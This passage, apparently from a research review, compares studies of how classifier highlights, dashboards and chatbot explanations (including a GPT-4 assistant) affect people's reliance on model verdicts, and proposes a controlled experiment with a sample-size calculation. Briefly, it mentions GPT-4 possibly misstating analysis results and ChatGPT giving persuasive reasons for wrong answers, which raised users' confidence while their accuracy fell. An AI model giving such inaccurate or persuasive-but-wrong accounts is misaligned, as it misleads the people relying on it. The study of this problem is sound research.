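The researchers looked at cases where the person initially disagreed with the model. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer when it was right, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right.

| Form of explanation | Switched to a right verdict | Kept their own right answer | Final accuracy |
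|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat menu | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat menu that compares reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every form of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer, and the GPT-4 assistant did so significantly more than the dashboard. Only the plain chat menu made people significantly more likely to switch to a right answer. These effects largely cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly.

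According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but its tests showed no significant gain over the dashboard. People who used the GPT-4 assistant were significantly worse than the other explanation groups at naming the features that mattered most to the model, although they spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He and colleagues suggest that fluent explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misstated some of the results, as several of the language models tested by Van den Bulck and colleagues did. A researcher would have to check the assistant's replies against the analyses to distinguish between these explanations.

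*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model assistant with a fixed page of questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals using a transparent model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw plots of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Participants could use the assistant or the page only while they were learning, so the final test measured what they remembered.

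Participants' predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals and the model's by 121, so participants recognised and corrected some of the model's mistakes. The researchers found no difference between the assistant and the fixed page, and participants made only modest use of either. If the groups were equal in size, the study had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. This preliminary result cannot rule out a useful benefit.

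| Study | Who answered questions | Comparison | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | a hidden human expert | reading | choose a classifier by its highlights |
| He and colleagues | a menu system or GPT-4 | a dashboard | accept or reject a loan model's verdict |
| Kruschel and colleagues | a language model | fixed questions and answers | predict rentals without assistance |

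The three results are compatible. The first study compared talking to an expert with reading alone, and people could choose well only by understanding the explanations. The loan study compared conversation to a dashboard that offered the same kinds of explanation, and people could do fairly well by agreeing with the model. A researcher could find out which difference matters by repeating the image experiment with a language model in place of the hidden expert.

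Asking a chatbot further questions does not always improve people's decisions. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used the real ChatGPT to answer questions, then tried again with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### What differs between the two kinds of study

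A chatbot's explanation can add facts, such as the population of Brazil, while a list of highlighted words only directs people to text they already have. The proof by Guo and colleagues therefore does not apply directly to chatbot explanations, and even an ideal decision-maker could learn from them. Unlike highlighting, these explanations can also introduce false facts.

The word "explanation" also means different things in these studies. Lai and Tan's highlights came from the weights that produced the verdict. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. Its replies gave reasons for the answer but did not describe how any model had reached it. People relied on them anyway, so neither kind of study shows that explanations persuade users because they are faithful.

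Length and fluency matter more with chatbots than with word lists, since a list of ten words can hardly be eloquent. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, extra sentences raised people's confidence even though they added no useful information.

People may also bring stronger beliefs to a familiar chatbot than to an unnamed classifier. Kim and colleagues told participants that Theta used technology similar to ChatGPT's, but did not test whether this mattered. Lai and Tan varied what they told people about their classifier. People told it was only 50 per cent accurate still followed it more than people told nothing. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the effect.

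All these experiments used questions with known answers. When a user asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel, there is no known answer, so "following wrong advice" is hard to define. Applying results from either kind of study to open questions requires great caution.

### What recurs in both

In most of these studies, adding an explanation made people agree with the system more, including when it was wrong. This happened with random highlights, dashboards and fluent paragraphs. The main exception is the fact-checking study, where everyone had documents to read.

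In both settings, people's confidence also did not match their performance. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, while their accuracy fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent. Users' survey reports that an explanation helped them are therefore poor evidence that it did, for both word lists and chatbots.

The more successful forms of help gave people something they could check or apply themselves. These were sources and visible contradictions in the chatbot studies, and general patterns for fake reviews. This generalization is plausible, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and no single study has tested it.

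### A direct test of transfer

A direct test would give the same people the same task with both systems. Hotel reviews would suit this test because the classifier's true explanation is known. The researcher would collect verdicts from the classifier and a chatbot, then keep only reviews on which they agree, including some on which both are wrong. Otherwise the classifier's higher accuracy on Chicago reviews could be mistaken for a benefit of word lists. Storing one chatbot verdict and explanation per review would ensure that everyone sees the same text.

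Each person would judge 40 different reviews, ten in each of four conditions:

| System | Real explanation | Control explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | the n-grams that contributed most | randomly chosen n-grams from the review |
| Chatbot | its written reason | an equally long reason built around randomly chosen phrases |

Half the participants would start with the classifier and half with the chatbot, and the researcher would rotate the reviews through the conditions. For each review, participants would give their own verdict, see the advice and explanation, and then give a final verdict. Afterwards, in separate tasks, they would predict how each system would judge edited reviews, judge some new reviews without help, and rate their trust.

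The main result would be the difference between the benefits of the two real explanations:

T = (C_real − C_control) − (L_real − L_control)

Here C is accuracy with the chatbot and L is accuracy with the classifier's list. The control explanations remove the effect of merely showing people something. If T is close to zero, the benefit is about the same size with both systems.

A non-significant result would not be enough to establish this. The researcher should instead decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points, and require the whole 95 per cent interval for T to lie between −5 and +5. If people are right about 75 per cent of the time, the variance of one person's T is about 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.075. For an 80 per cent chance of success when the true difference is zero, the number of people needed is

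n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.075 / 0.05² ≈ 315

This is about the size of Kim and colleagues' experiment. The number would be higher if some people benefited from explanations much more than others. The researcher should also check that the list outperforms its own control, because T would be zero if neither explanation helped anyone.

This version varies the format of the explanation (list or paragraph) along with the system (classifier or chatbot). A second group of the same size could see the formats swapped, with the classifier's n-grams written as prose and the chatbot's most influential phrases listed. If participants agree with wrong verdicts more often when they read prose, whichever system it describes, the wording is responsible. A third group could question the chatbot freely before deciding, which would show whether results from stored explanations hold in live conversation.
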